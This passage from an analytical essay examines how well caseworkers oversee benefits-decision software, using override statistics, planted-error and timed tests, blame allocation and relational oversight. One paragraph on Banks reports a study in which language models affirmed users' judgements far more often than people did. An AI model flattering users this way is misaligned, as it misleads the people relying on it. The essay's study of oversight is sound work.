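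These caseworkers overrode the software 6% of the time, but we can conclude almost nothing from that rate alone. The table compares them with two imaginary teams that override the same software equally often.

| Team | Overrides | Errors corrected | Sound decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left | Machine errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited caseworkers | 60 | 36 | 24 | 68 | 55% |
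| Team that overrides at random | 60 | About 5 | About 55 | About 130 | About 94% |
| Team that overrides only errors | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 25% |

A low override rate can be equally misleading. If the software made only five errors in 1,000 claims and caseworkers corrected all five, their control would be excellent, but the override rate would be 0.5%. A manager who set a minimum override rate to prove that staff were independent would encourage them to reverse sound decisions.

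A more informative measure compares how often caseworkers override wrong recommendations with how often they override right ones. Here they overrode 45% of the wrong recommendations (36 of 80) and 2.6% of the right ones (24 of 920). If they had overridden the same number at random, both rates would be about 6%, so they can clearly tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent.

Reviewers improve the overall result only if more than half of their overrides are right. In the audit, 60% were right, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 71%, so the auditors could not rule out that the review does no good on balance.

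The total can also hide who is harmed by the remaining errors. Suppose 50 of the software's 80 errors were wrong refusals and 30 were wrong payments, and caseworkers corrected 10 of the refusals and 26 of the payments. The office would still have 68 wrong decisions, but 40 of the 50 people the software wrongly refused would have received nothing. The caseworkers would have controlled the office's losses much better than the harm to claimants.

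### Tests of control

Few offices can investigate 1,000 claims in full, but they can use planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for keeping reviewers alert, to measure how much the software's recommendation determines the decision. An office could take 40 old claims with known answers and show each one to several caseworkers, giving half of the caseworkers the right recommendation and half the wrong one. Suppose caseworkers decide correctly 95% of the time with the right recommendation and 50% of the time with the wrong one. Reversing the recommendation then changes their accuracy on the same claims by 45 percentage points. The difference would be small if they were relying mainly on the evidence in the file.

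The planted errors should resemble mistakes the software has made, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. The office also needs to include correct recommendations, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

In a blind second review, another caseworker decides the claim without seeing the recommendation or the first decision, and a senior panel investigates any disagreement. This can reveal errors that the first caseworker accepted. In the audit, the 940 accepted recommendations contained 44 errors, so a random sample of 200 would contain about nine. If the office found nine, it would estimate about 42 errors among the 940, with a plausible range of about 22 to 78. That is precise enough to show that many errors are getting through. The review will miss errors that both caseworkers make, so the panel should also investigate some of the claims on which they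 agree.

Timed interventions test whether people can act in time to prevent harm. The office can send a faulty test claim through the normal process and record when the caseworker receives it, when she reverses the decision and when the payment stops. Suppose the 50 files arrive at 16:30 and payments go out at 17:00. If the office needs 10 minutes to withdraw a payment, she must finish by 16:50. If she takes four minutes to read a file properly, she can review only five of the 50 in time. The office cannot claim she controls the other 45, even if it has given her authority over them and she has never missed an error.

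The same method can show why reviewers miss errors. If the office allows twice as much time for some randomly chosen batches and caseworkers catch many more planted errors in them, the main problem is lack of time. If extra time makes no difference, the office should look at the information on the screen or at the training. A blind sample or a timed drill provides evidence about whether the reviews that do take place are meaningful, but it does not make the unreviewed decisions compliant with British law, which applies to each decision.

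### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest to a failure often takes the blame for it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Laux explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas in Elish's version a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology. His example is two Boeing crashes that were first blamed on the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. Chiodo and colleagues report that criminal liability for the Uber test car's crash also fell on the operator, despite the late warning and the company's poor safety culture. They add that blaming the person can let a faulty system stay in use.

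The benefits office creates the same risk. A caseworker has signed each of the 44 errors that passed, so each looks like her mistake.

The best reply is that Elish objects to blame without control, not to individual review. A caseworker who has enough time, understands the software and can stop a wrong refusal is not a scapegoat if she carelessly approves one. Claimants also benefit from an identifiable official who can hear their side and reverse the decision. Without one, the office may blame the supplier and the supplier may blame the office's data. To keep this benefit without creating a crumple zone, the office should record what the caseworker could see, how long she had and whether her correction could have taken effect. This reply works for the five files she has time to read, but Elish's objection still applies to the other 45.

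### Whether oversight policies help

In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Ben Green argues more broadly that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that policies demand of them, and that the policies can therefore make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The poor results of people who have the final say over an accurate tool support his first claim, as does the audit, in which more than half of the errors passed.

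Defenders of individual review can point out that its value varies greatly between tasks. The social workers in Grimon and Mills' trial could correct for what the risk score left out. A caseworker may learn by phone that a claimant's large deposit was a loan from her sister. Average accuracy alone does not show how much this matters to the claimant. In the audit, 80 decisions would have been wrong without the review, instead of 68.

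But if each review takes 10 minutes, the office spends about 167 hours to avoid 12 errors, or roughly 14 hours per error. It might do better to correct the software, or to give caseworkers more time on claims where they are likely to have information the software lacks. Green is therefore right to demand evidence, even though individual review can pass the test in some settings. A government that requires human review should state which errors it expects reviewers to catch and check whether they do.

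### Oversight as a relation among people

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that regulators focus too much on the relation between one person and one machine. She proposes that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. A caseworker learns what a suspicious claim looks like partly by discussing claims with colleagues, but may stop asking them if a score seems certain. Developers need to watch how caseworkers actually work, and caseworkers can help them repair the data.

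Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. She infers that professionals who rely on such systems may become less tolerant of criticism. The study concerns conversational assistants, so it is weaker evidence about software that only displays a score. Her essay is theoretical and does not measure whether people catch more errors when their relationships are better.

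The argument for individual review is strongest here when time is short. Colleagues can discuss a pattern of errors next week, but someone has to stop a wrong refusal before a claimant's rent is due. If everyone around the system is responsible for oversight, a claimant may find that nobody has the authority to reopen her case.

Banks's proposal is more persuasive for errors that repeat. Suppose 30 of the 44 uncorrected errors came from the same misreading of irregular wages. Caseworkers reviewing files alone might each see two or three of these and treat them as isolated mistakes. If they compared cases and told the developers, one correction to the software could remove all 30. The other 14 would still need a caseworker who reads the file and can change the decision in time.
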